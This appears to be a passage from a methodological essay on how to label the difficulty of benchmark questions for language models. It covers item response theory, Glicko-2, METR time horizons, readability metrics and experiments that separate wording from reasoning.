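Estimates from separate panels can be on different scales because the predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the builder has to choose where zero is. If the builder fits each panel separately and sets its average ability to zero, the same item can have a difficulty of 1 on the weaker panel's scale and −1 on the stronger panel's. The builder can line up the scales if the panels have some respondents or items in common. For example, if a model in both panels has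 an ability of 1 on the weaker panel's scale and −1 on the stronger panel's, the builder adds 2 to every ability and difficulty from the stronger panel. In practice, one shared model is too few because each estimate contains some error.

This correction is most useful when different respondents have answered different items, as in Pelánek and colleagues' Python data, where the students who reached the later exercises had more practice. In CARTE, every model answered every question. When the data are complete like this, the Rasch model puts the items in the same order as their error rates, because an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many respondents got it right.

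Under the Rasch model, an item of difficulty 1 is hard for a respondent with ability −1 and easy for one with ability 3, so the benchmark builder still has to choose whose performance the label should describe.

The Rasch model also can't correct for different questions being hard for different panels. Models trained mainly on French text might answer a question about Breton vocabulary correctly more often than an algebra question, while models trained on mathematics might do the opposite. The Rasch model can account for one panel being stronger overall than another, but it can't reverse the order of difficulty of two questions from one panel to the next.

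### Discrimination, guessing and several abilities

The Rasch model is the simplest member of *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and respondent ability together. Two common extensions give each item a number for discrimination and a number for guessing:

P(correct) = guessing + (1 − guessing) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty))).

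The guessing number is the chance that a very weak respondent answers a question correctly, which is around 0.2 for a question with five options. Leaving it out makes very hard questions look easier than they are. If nobody on a panel knows the answer to such a question, every panel member has ability 0, and 20 percent guess correctly, the Rasch model would give the question a difficulty of only 1.4.

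Discrimination is how sharply an item separates respondents whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below. With a discrimination of 2, a respondent 1 point above the difficulty has an 88 percent chance of answering correctly, and one 1 point below has a 12 percent chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62 and 38 percent.

When items differ in discrimination, a single difficulty number may not rank them correctly for every respondent. Suppose a trivia question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, while an algebra question has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A respondent with ability −1 has a 38 percent chance of answering the trivia question correctly and a 5 percent chance on the algebra question, so the algebra question is harder for them. For a respondent with ability 2, the chances are 73 percent on the trivia question and 95 percent on the algebra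 question, which makes the algebra question the easier of the two.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, estimated discrimination for seven benchmarks. They used answers from 140 models for MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and from 2,211 models for each of the other six. In this kind of fit, a right answer raises a model's fitted ability more when the item has higher discrimination. The more discrimination varied within a benchmark, the more the ranking of models by fitted ability differed from their ranking by plain accuracy.

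All of these formulas assume that respondents differ in only one ability. Qu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work, since a benchmark that covers many academic subjects, such as MMLU-Pro, may require several. If many models in a panel are good at law and few are good at chemistry, the law questions will appear easier and the chemistry questions harder than with a more balanced panel. Researchers can fit several abilities, but then a question's difficulty depends on which ability the benchmark's builder wants to measure.

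### Small panels and related models

CARTE's panel of 32 models is small for labelling individual items. If the models were a random sample of similar models, a score of 40 percent on a question would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Models from the same family often make the same mistakes, which widens the margin. If the panel consisted of 16 pairs of models that gave identical answers, the margin would be 24 points.

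*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 35 language models on 2,000 mathematics questions. The language models ranged widely in ability, from an old Mistral model that got 13 percent right to QwQ-32B, which got 95 percent. This range is useful because a model's answers give the most information about questions near its own ability. A very strong model helps little in telling two easy questions apart, since it will get both right. But 13 of the 35 are Qwen models or were built on them. If these models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will be rated harder than they would be with a more varied panel.

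Li and colleagues also thought that 35 respondents were too few, so they added 400 simulated ones. A neural network trained on the real answers generated half of them. For the other half, they drew right and wrong answers at random according to each question's pass rate. To test the fit, they hid 20 percent of the answers and had the model predict them. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model rated the right one as more likely to be right 89.8 percent of the time without the simulated respondents and 91.3 percent with them.

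That is a small improvement in predicting the same 35 models. The simulated respondents make up 92 percent of the enlarged panel, but all their answers derive from those of the real models, so they can't show how a new kind of model would do. They could also make the difficulty estimates look more precise than data from 35 models can justify.

Estimating more numbers for each question didn't clearly help. With the same settings, adding discrimination reduced the prediction score from 91.3 to 86.6 percent, and adding both discrimination and guessing gave 91.0 percent. Other settings raised the score with only discrimination added to 90.9 percent. The Rasch model therefore seems a reasonable choice for a panel of this size, even if the questions differ in discrimination.

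The software may also matter. Li and colleagues used the program py-irt, which Qu and colleagues found much less accurate than the alternatives in simulations that included discrimination. Another popular program, mirt, failed to reach a solution on four of Qu and colleagues' six largest benchmarks.

### Easy2Hard-Bench

In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) computed difficulty numbers for six datasets. They used people's results for three datasets and, for the other three, results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

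| Dataset | Items | Whose results | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests (AMC, AIME, HMMT) | 3,975 | Students | Item response theory |
| Codeforces programming problems | 7,663 | Contestants | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess chess puzzles | 76,763 | Players | Glicko-2 |
| GSM8K word problems | 1,319 | Models | Item response theory |
| ARC science questions | 1,172 | Models | Item response theory |
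| Winogrande commonsense questions | 1,267 | Models | Item response theory |

The difficulty scores run from 0 to 1. In one contest problem, one person ices a cupcake every 20 seconds and another every 30, and the solver must work out how many they can ice together in five minutes. Its difficulty is 0.134. A problem about how many different integers can appear in a 16-by-16 table, with at most four different integers in any row or column, has a difficulty of 0.784. Ding and colleagues scaled each dataset separately, so the scores are comparable only within a dataset.

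For the mathematics contests, Ding and colleagues had the percentage of students who solved each problem. Students usually take a given contest only once, so few respondents could be used to compare one year's problems with the next. They therefore assumed that the students who enter a contest are equally able every year. If an unusually strong group entered one year, that year's problems would look easier than they were.

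They also removed the answer options from the AMC problems, although the students had seen them. The guessing number in their formula corrects for lucky picks, but students can also use the options to rule out answers or catch their own mistakes. A model that isn't shown the options can't do this, so the difficulty numbers may be too low for the new versions of the problems.

Ding and colleagues rate Codeforces and Lichess problems with Glicko-2, a rating system for chess players. They treat each attempt at a problem as a game between the solver and the problem. A success raises the solver's rating and lowers the problem's, and a failure does the reverse. An unexpected result changes the ratings more than an expected one.

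Glicko-2's formula for the chance of winning is almost the same as the Rasch model's, but it also allows for uncertainty in the ratings. A solver rated 1 point above a problem has a 73 percent chance if the problem's rating is exact. If the problem's rating has a standard error of 2 points, the predicted chance drops to 66 percent. Glicko-2 also lets ratings change over time, which suits Codeforces and Lichess because people improve with practice. The basic Rasch model would give a contestant a single ability that applied both when they were a beginner and five years later.

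Some of the resulting difficulty estimates are very uncertain. For example, an easy Codeforces problem, finding the smallest number above n that is divisible by k, has a difficulty of 0.062 with an uncertainty of 0.122. An estimate this uncertain can be used to label a problem "easy", but not to rank it precisely among other easy problems.

Ding and colleagues had no records of people's answers for GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, so they fitted item response models to leaderboard results. They chose which language models to include by searching for the group whose results gave the difficulty order closest to people's judgements, so those judgements can't serve as an independent check on the labels.

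### Solving time

Error rates are not much use if everyone eventually gets the answer. Two programming tasks might both have an error rate of zero even if one takes five minutes and the other takes a week. In that case a benchmark builder can measure difficulty by solving time.

The best-known current example comes from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 percent *time horizon* is the length of task that it should complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. People attempt the tasks to provide human times, and each model attempts each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers then fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

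P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log(time horizon) − log(human time)))).

This has the same form as the Rasch model with discrimination, but an item's difficulty is the logarithm of the time people took on it instead of an estimate from the models' answers. With natural logarithms, a model with a time horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 has a 50 percent chance of success on a one-hour task, 80 percent on a 15-minute task and 20 percent on a four-hour task.

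In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite.

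Human solving times are harder to measure for longer tasks. In version 1.1, METR had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, so the difficulty labels for most of these tasks are again based on judgement. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as one reason why time horizons for the latest models were so uncertain by March. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Another reason was the small number of long tasks. Many of the tasks are also similar to one another. METR (2026) describes the suite as about 230 tasks from about 80 families, so it provides less independent evidence than 230 unrelated tasks would.

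Even measured times can understate a task's difficulty. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR averages only the successful human attempts. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Taking failed attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but it changed the estimated doubling time of those horizons by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The problem therefore matters more for task labels than for the trend in AI progress.

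A task that takes people longer isn't always harder for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how difficult the 228 tasks were for 26 AI models, and compared these estimates with the human times. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. If a builder labelled 3-minute tasks easy and 25-minute tasks medium, models would probably do about equally well on both.

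Solving time also includes work that is slow but not difficult. Correcting the same spelling mistake by hand in 500 files might take a person all afternoon, while finding the one wrong line in a short program might take ten minutes but require much more thought. The longer task would be trivial for a model that can write a script to correct the files.

### The same number for different reasons

None of these methods can show why a question is hard. On a complete table, the Rasch model gives the same difficulty to any two questions with the same pass rate. The question about Cara, which is hard because of its wording, could therefore get the same difficulty as a plainly worded question about the ages of ten siblings, which takes more reasoning.

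Adding discrimination doesn't solve this. Stronger models tend to know more words as well as reason better, so a question that is hard only because of its vocabulary may still separate strong models from weak ones very well. Solving times have the same limitation, since people may spend a long time on a question because they have to reread it.

Li and colleagues used their Rasch difficulties to train a program that predicts which of two questions is harder, then rewarded another model for rewriting questions so that the program predicted they would be harder. Some of the rewrites changed only the wording or the numbers, or added irrelevant information, without changing the depth of reasoning required. Accuracy still fell from 80.0 to 68.6 percent on the easiest group of these questions, and from 62.5 to 43.8 percent on the hardest. Labels computed from those answers would mark the new versions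 as harder, and a reader could easily conclude that they required more reasoning.

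## Whether harder wording goes with harder questions

Pass rates and solving times can't show whether wording made a question hard, so some researchers measure the wording separately and check whether people or models do worse on questions with harder wording. Their results conflict, and neither a clear correlation nor a clear lack of one would show how much difficulty the wording causes.

### How to measure wording

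Take these two sentences:

> My grandmother is eating a banana in the kitchen.

> The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat.

A young child could understand the sentence about the grandmother, while most adults would have to read the one about the man twice. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives them school grades in the opposite order. The grandmother sentence has 9 words and 15 syllables, so its grade is

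0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × (15 / 9) − 15.59 = 7.6.

The sentence about the man has 11 words but only 13 syllables, so its grade is

0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × (13 / 11) − 15.59 = 2.6.

The formula works better on long passages, where odd sentences average out, but many benchmark questions are only a sentence or two.

The sentence about the man comes from Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. They also wrote an untangled version: "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat." It states the same facts with the same eleven words, so its grade is also 2.6. Any measure that only counts words and syllables will give the nested and untangled versions the same score.

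Another way to measure wording is to check how common the words are, for example in film and television subtitles. Average word frequency can mislead, though. "The" occurs tens of thousands of times per million words, so adding one "the" to a question changes the average far more than replacing "younger" with "puisne". The Dale-Chall formula instead uses sentence length and the share of words not on a list of familiar ones. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) uses both Dale-Chall and Flesch-Kincaid because readability has no agreed definition. Neither frequencies nor lists detect common words used in uncommon roles. In "The complex houses married soldiers", another of Amouyal and colleagues' sentences, "complex" is a noun and "houses" is a verb.

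*Surprisal* measures how unpredictable each word is:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it).

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first assume the man hunted the deer, so "ran" is unexpected and has a high surprisal. Linguists call this a *garden-path sentence* because it leads readers to an interpretation they then have to give up.

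But a word can be unpredictable without being hard to understand, like the number on a lottery ticket. Averaging unpredictability across words can also hide one difficult word. Nine words of 4 bits and one of 14 bits have the same average as ten words of 5 bits. Readers can also misunderstand a sentence without being surprised by it. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that people can ignore every head injury, but most readers take it to mean the opposite.

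Researchers can also count how far apart grammatically linked words are. In the nested sentence, "sat" comes nine words after its subject, "man", "called" comes five words after "teacher", and "liked" comes right after "student", so the average distance is 5. In the untangled version it is 1.7. This measure reflects how long a reader must remember a noun before reaching its verb, but it can fail on garden-path sentences. In "The chef hired last month worked overtime", readers may first think the chef hired someone. Putting "which was" before "hired" prevents the mistake but moves "worked" two words further from "chef", so by this measure the clearer sentence is harder.

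### Hard passages and hard questions

Sugawara, Kido and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension*, took 100 questions from each of six reading comprehension datasets. Annotators marked which of 13 skills each question required, such as arithmetic or working out what a pronoun refers to. The Wikipedia passages in SQuAD were harder to read than the stories in MCTest, which were written at a child's level. Their average Flesch-Kincaid grades were 14.7 and 3.6. But the MCTest questions required slightly more skills, 1.56 on average compared with 1.28 for SQuAD. A solver could often answer a SQuAD question by finding a single sentence.

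Across all six datasets, the number of skills a question required correlated with Flesch-Kincaid grade (0.34) and sentence length (0.42). These figures may overstate the link, because one of the 13 skills was understanding sentences with several clauses, which longer sentences are more likely to require. The researchers also had no data on who answered the questions correctly, and assumed that a question requiring more skills was harder.

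Sugawara did collect answers in a later study with a different team, *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022). They paid crowdworkers to write 4,340 multiple-choice questions, 620 for each of seven sources of passages. For half of the questions, the writers had to try to fool a language model. Other workers and eight models then answered the questions. The researchers defined difficulty as people's accuracy minus the models' average accuracy. The table gives results for the questions whose answers two checkers both confirmed.

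| Source of passages | People (%) | Models (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 95.8 | 74.7 | 21.1 |
| School English exams | 94.9 | 76.1 | 18.8 |
| Wikipedia, science | 94.4 | 78.6 | 15.8 |
| Graduate admission exams | 93.2 | 78.5 | 14.8 |
| Project Gutenberg fiction | 90.3 | 78.4 | 11.9 |
| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5 | 80.2 | 11.2 |
| *Slate* magazine | 91.8 | 80.8 | 11.0 |

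The children's stories had the largest gap, although Sugawara and colleagues had expected harder passages to produce harder questions. Across all valid questions, the gap had a correlation of 0.01 with passage length, 0.02 with average word frequency and almost exactly 0 with surprisal. Its correlation with Flesch-Kincaid grade was −0.08, so passages that were harder to read tended to have very slightly smaller gaps. They suggest that people make more mistakes on complex passages.

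If that is right, the gap is a poor way to detect the effect of wording. Suppose dense wording lowers people's accuracy from 95 to 85 percent and the models' accuracy from 80 to 70 percent. The question is harder for both, but the gap is still 15 points. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with people's accuracy alone, and the correlation with Flesch-Kincaid grade was still only −0.06. This is better evidence against a large effect, although the scores were very noisy because each question's score was based on only three people's answers.

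The type of reasoning mattered more. Sugawara and colleagues sorted 980 questions by the kind of comprehension they required. Questions involving logic, arithmetic, or places and times were more common where people's accuracy exceeded the models' by at least 40 points than where the gap was 20 points or less. But none of these types was significantly harder when judged by people's accuracy alone, so the result mainly shows where the models lagged behind people. The models were versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are far weaker than current ones, so the pattern may no longer hold.

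The study also tested the wording of passages much more than the wording of questions. The instructions were to write challenging questions whatever the passage, so a writer with an easy story could compensate with a harder question. One question about a child's surprise party has four options that differ only in who was invited and by whom, so a solver has to read them carefully even though the story is simple. These results are a good reason not to label a question hard just because its passage is hard to read, but they provide little evidence about questions that are themselves hard to read.

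### A finance exam with little variation in wording

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, gave three stronger models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, 1,560 multiple-choice questions from mock exams for the CFA, a three-level qualification for financial analysts. They measured wording with Flesch Reading Ease, which uses the same two inputs as Flesch-Kincaid but gives higher scores to easier text. For all three models, the median readability score was nearly the same for questions answered correctly and incorrectly. The researchers concluded that simpler wording was unlikely to help.

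Their analysis of mistakes supports this, at least for Level II. When o1 had access to extracts from the official course material, it made 38 mistakes at that level. The researchers attributed 30 to missing or incorrect knowledge, 3 to calculation and 5 to reasoning. Misreading the question counted as a reasoning error, so misreading can explain at most 5 of them.

The comparison of medians is weaker evidence. The Level II and III questions are similar in style, with most scores in the mid-40s. Level I has more varied wording, but o1 got only 47 of its 900 questions wrong, which leaves few wrong answers to compare.

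When a benchmark's questions vary little in reading difficulty, the correlation between reading difficulty and pass rate can be weak even if harder wording lowers pass rates. Suppose that in two benchmarks, each extra school grade of reading difficulty lowers a question's pass rate by 2 percentage points, while unrelated causes make pass rates vary with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points. If reading grades have a standard deviation of 4 in the first benchmark and 1 in the second, the correlations will be about −0.30 and −0.08. The second is easy to dismiss, although rewriting a question to make it one grade harder would have the same effect in both benchmarks.

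### Word problems, where wording predicts failure

Several studies have found that wording predicts mistakes on grade-school mathematics problems. In *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?*, Srivatsa and Kochmar (2024) had four open models attempt each GSM8K question five times. They then trained simple programs to predict which questions a model would always or never get right, using features of the wording, the mathematics and the outside knowledge required. The number of noun phrases was the most useful feature overall. Flesch-Kincaid grade and the depth of the sentences' grammatical trees were also among the top ten.

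"Mia has three red pens, five blue pens and two green pens" has more noun phrases than "Mia has three pens", and a question about it will probably need more arithmetic. The number of noun phrases could therefore predict failure even if the models had no trouble with the wording.

To reduce this problem, Srivatsa and Kochmar sorted the questions into 100 groups, each with similar mathematics, and looked for correlations within each group. In one group of 14 questions, word rarity had a correlation of −0.82 with the models' success rate. In another group of 51, Flesch-Kincaid grade had a correlation of −0.51. They reported five such correlations from four groups, each strong enough to occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Checking ten features in all 100 groups would produce about one such result by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain all five, but they are selected examples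 and may not be typical of GSM8K.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?*, found that GPT-3.5 failed more often on longer GSM8K problems. To check whether longer problems simply needed more reasoning, they counted the steps in GPT-3.5's solutions. They found no clear trend between the number of steps and problem length (p = 0.15), so they ruled out this explanation. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because the test could have missed a real link, and the steps in a model's solution may not be the steps the problem needs.

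In their next, more convincing test, they had GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly add story details to the problems while keeping the conditions, their order and the answers the same. The average length grew from 77 to 386 tokens, and the average accuracy of four commercial models fell by about 15 percentage points. Some rewrites may have been faulty, but reviewers found 94.5 percent of a sample acceptable, so faults are unlikely to explain most of the drop. *Syntactic Blind Spots* also rewrote mathematics problems, but changed their grammar.

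Without such rewrites, the mix of questions in a benchmark can even make harder wording look helpful. Consider an invented benchmark of 200 questions, where dense wording always lowers a model's accuracy by 10 points:

| Reasoning depth | Plain wording | Dense wording |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 90% correct (10 questions) | 80% correct (90 questions) |
| Six steps | 50% correct (90 questions) | 40% correct (10 questions) |

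Overall, the model gets 76 percent of the densely worded questions right and 54 percent of the plain ones. This could happen in a benchmark that mixes short, hard contest problems with long, easy word problems.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

A program that can predict how hard a question is from its text may be responding to the wording. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) trained such a program on GSM8K in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had a small DeepSeek model attempt each problem 100 times, with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. They labelled roughly the fifth of problems with the highest success rates as easy, the fifth with the lowest as hard, and the rest as medium. They then trained a copy of the same model to predict these labels from the text of the problem.

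The trained model labelled 66.3 percent of the test problems correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was given only one example of each level, labelled 41.6 percent correctly. Always answering "medium" would be right 59 percent of the time, because 760 of the 1,294 test problems were medium. The trained model was therefore only seven or eight percentage points more accurate than that simple rule, and o4-mini was much less accurate than the rule.

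Brown and colleagues think the trained model used linguistic clues, such as "calculate" in easy problems and "prove" in hard ones. "Prove" can't help much in GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. The text also contains the quantities and relationships that determine how many steps a solver needs. A program could estimate the number of steps from these, without using grammar or vocabulary, and still predict difficulty fairly well. Predicting difficulty from text may therefore be useful for labelling questions, but its success doesn't show that wording causes the difficulty.

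A more direct test is to predict difficulty from readability and vocabulary scores alone. In *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2024) used these scores to predict what share of models would fail each question. They report R², the share of the variation in difficulty that the predictions explain. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative R² means they are worse. R² was −0.07 for questions from the American law school admission test and −0.15 for a task about logical fallacies, but 0.85 for questions about computer security.

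Taken at face value, the results show that wording explains almost none of the difficulty in the two reasoning tasks and most of it in computer security. But the computer security questions come from MMLU, which has only about 100 test questions on that subject, while Moros-Daval and colleagues list more than a thousand entries for each task. Many entries are therefore probably altered copies of the same questions, for example with typing errors added. If copies of one question were in both the training and the test data, the program could have matched them by their scores and repeated the difficulty from the training data. So the 0.85 may be poor evidence of how well readability predicts the difficulty of new questions.

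### Seven hard sentence structures

Amouyal and colleagues avoided most of these problems by writing sentences in pairs, one with a structure known to confuse people and one without it. People and 31 models answered questions about sentences covering seven such structures, and the questions require very little reasoning. The table gives an example of each hard version and the average accuracy on all sentences of that kind. GPT-5's results are from its low reasoning setting.

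| Sentence | Question | Correct answer | People (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13 | 32 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | No | 19 | 45 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes | 28 | 83 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | No | 30 | 45 |
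| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 37 | 100 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | No | 42 | 65 |

Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50 percent accuracy, so people did worse than chance on six of the structures. The test conditions made the sentences especially hard for them, because they saw one word every half second, couldn't go back, and had five seconds to answer. People taking an ordinary exam can reread a sentence, and the models had the whole sentence available at once.

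The answer key also contributed to the low scores. For sentences like the one about the deer, people were right only 19 percent of the time even when they read the clearer version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." Most of them presumably inferred that the man was hunting the deer, which is reasonable but wrong under the answer key because the sentence doesn't state it. The confusing grammar lowered accuracy by another six points, to 13 percent. Without the clearer version for comparison, a researcher might have blamed the grammar for nearly all of the mistakes.

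GPT-5 had almost no trouble with nested sentences but averaged only 47 percent on the four garden-path structures (the sentences about the deer, the soldiers, the policeman and the chef). Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models can keep more of a sentence in memory than people can, but still struggle to drop a wrong interpretation. At the high reasoning setting, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 29 to 55 points on the garden-path structures and reached 88.9 percent overall. Even models that outscored people could do relatively badly on the structures that people found hard. The order of difficulty for o4-mini had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the order for people.

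Whether a hard structure lowers accuracy depends on how capable the model is. The weakest models often did badly on both versions of a sentence, and the strongest often did well on both. For example, the Llama models with up to 11 billion parameters did worse on nested sentences than on the untangled versions, but those with 90 billion did not. Each nested sentence has the same words as its untangled version, so both get the same Flesch-Kincaid grade. A researcher who measured wording only by that grade would find no relationship with accuracy in these pairs for any panel of models, even one that did much worse on the nested sentences.

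## Experiments that change wording or reasoning one at a time

Amouyal and colleagues changed only the grammar of their sentences, and their questions needed hardly any reasoning. To find out how much wording adds to the difficulty of a question that does need reasoning, a researcher has to change the two separately. The simplest way is a *two-by-two design*, with four versions of each question. Take this one:

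> Tom has three boxes of four pens. He gives away five pens. How many pens does he have left?

It takes two steps, 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 5 = 7. A version with complex wording needs the same two steps:

> Of the pens that the boxes that Tom has, three in number and each holding four, contain, he gives away five. How many does he retain?

For a six-step version, the researcher continues the plain story. Tom buys as many pens as he has left, finds six more, divides all his pens equally among four bags and takes one pen out of the first bag. The question is how many pens that bag now holds. The fourth version tells this longer story in complex grammar.

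Suppose a model attempts many sets of questions like this, with these results:

| | Plain wording | Complex wording | Cost of complex wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Six steps | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Cost of four more steps | 25 points | 30 points | |

Complex wording lowers scores by 12.5 points on average, and the extra steps lower them by 27.5. The *interaction* is how much the effect of one change depends on the other. Here it is 5 points, because complex wording lowers scores by 15 points on long problems and 10 on short ones.

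Suppose a benchmark's easy tier contains only plain two-step questions and its hard tier only complex six-step ones. Its builder would see only the model's scores of 95 percent and 55 percent, a gap of 40 points. The full table shows that 10 of those points come from wording, 25 from the number of steps and 5 from the interaction between them. But if the model had scored 60 percent on complex two-step questions and 90 percent on plain six-step ones, wording would account for 35 points and steps for 5, and the gap would still be 40. The builder couldn't tell these cases apart, however many questions the two tiers contained.

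The interaction between wording and reasoning is harder to interpret than the two main effects because its direction depends on the scale. Complex wording raises the error rate from 5 to 15 percent on two-step questions and from 30 to 45 percent on six-step questions. In percentage points, the effect is larger for the six-step questions, at 15 points compared with 10. On the Rasch scale it is larger for the two-step questions, adding about 1.2 to their difficulty compared with 0.6 for the six-step ones. The interaction is also hard to measure precisely. With 100 unrelated questions in each cell, the margin of error on the 5-point interaction would be about 16 points. Writing four versions of each question, one per cell, usually reduces that margin.

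### Adding steps without adding words

The six-step story about Tom requires more reasoning than the two-step one, but it is also longer. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* (Daroczy, Meurers and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in research on people. Two-step word problems usually have longer sentences and state more facts than one-step problems, so if people make more mistakes on them, the cause could be the arithmetic, the language or the amount they have to remember.

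Their own experiment used 320 one-step problems in German. They made the arithmetic harder by changing only the numbers, since 14 + 39 requires carrying a digit and 11 + 12 doesn't. They made the wording harder by turning verbs into nouns, so a man who "earns" 15 euros became a man who is happy about "the earning" of 15 euros. The 25 adults in the analysis got 93 percent of the problems right on average, which leaves little room for differences in accuracy. The researchers' predictions were about response times, which can differ even when nearly every answer is right.

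Daroczy and colleagues also count misleading verbs, which suggest the wrong operation, as a linguistic factor. "Earned" suggests addition, but if a man has 56 euros now and earned 28, finding what he had at the start requires subtraction. All the problems with misleading verbs ask for the starting amount, while all the others ask for the final amount. The misleading problems therefore also require the solver to work backwards, which is arguably extra reasoning.

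An experiment can add reasoning steps without adding words by keeping the story and changing the question. In the long story about Tom, finding how many pens he had just after giving five away takes two steps, and finding how many are left in the first bag takes six. Both versions have the same grammar and nearly the same length, although the two-step version includes irrelevant sentences, which can make it harder.

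Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked easy, medium and hard questions about the same sentences, which had from one to six nested clauses. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", an easy question asks what the dog did, and a hard one asks what series of events led the dog to do it. Half of the sentences describe plausible events and half implausible ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering without extended thinking, had these accuracies:

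| Sentences | Nested clauses | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1 | 99.2% | 44.5% |
| Plausible | 6 | 80.9% | 18.0% |
| Implausible | 1 | 95.4% | 51.2% |
| Implausible | 6 | 43.0% | 15.6% |

For plausible sentences, the additional clauses lowered accuracy by 18 points on easy questions and 27 on hard ones. For implausible sentences the interaction reversed, with drops of 52 points on easy questions and 36 on hard ones. One reason may be that accuracy on the hard questions started at about 50 percent, so it had less room to drop. With extended thinking, the drop on easy questions shrank to 5 points for plausible sentences and 7 for implausible ones.

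Grammar alone doesn't explain these lower scores, because each nested clause also adds a character and an event, which lengthens the chain of causes that a hard question asks about. To separate the effect of grammar from that of the longer chain, Madhusudan and colleagues would need an untangled version of each sentence, like those Amouyal and colleagues wrote. The answer key may also explain some of the low scores on hard questions. One hard question asks for the consequence of the dog's "involvement", and the expected answer is "none", although a reader could sensibly reply that the dog barked.

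Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, removed the words altogether. They gave seven models bare calculations and tried to vary one demand at a time. When each result fed into the next, GPT-4o Mini got every answer right up to four steps and none right from five, and no model got any right at twelve. When the models had to add up separate products, as in 3 × 2 + 6 × 5, all seven were perfect with up to 12 products and failed somewhere between 20 and 30. Patil and colleagues attribute this to the models' architecture, because models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters failed at the same point. A limit on answer length could produce the same pattern, so I would want that ruled out first.

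*CogniLoad* (2025) uses logic puzzles written in words and independently varies their length, the difficulty of their logic and the density of irrelevant statements. This can help show how wording and reasoning interact, which bare calculations can't do.

### Simpler wording in school tests

Educational researchers rewrote test questions long before anyone gave such questions to language models. In *The Language Factor in Mathematics Tests* (2001), Abedi and Lord simplified the English in questions from a US national mathematics test. For example, "If ☐ represents the number of newspapers that Lee delivers each day" became "Lee delivers ☐ newspapers each day". They then gave 1,174 eighth-grade students tests containing both original and simplified questions.

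Scores on the simplified questions were slightly higher. Students in low-level and average mathematics classes benefited most, along with English learners and students from poorer families. This suggests that part of the original difficulty came from the language, but students weak at mathematics would also have benefited if the rewriting had accidentally made the mathematics easier.

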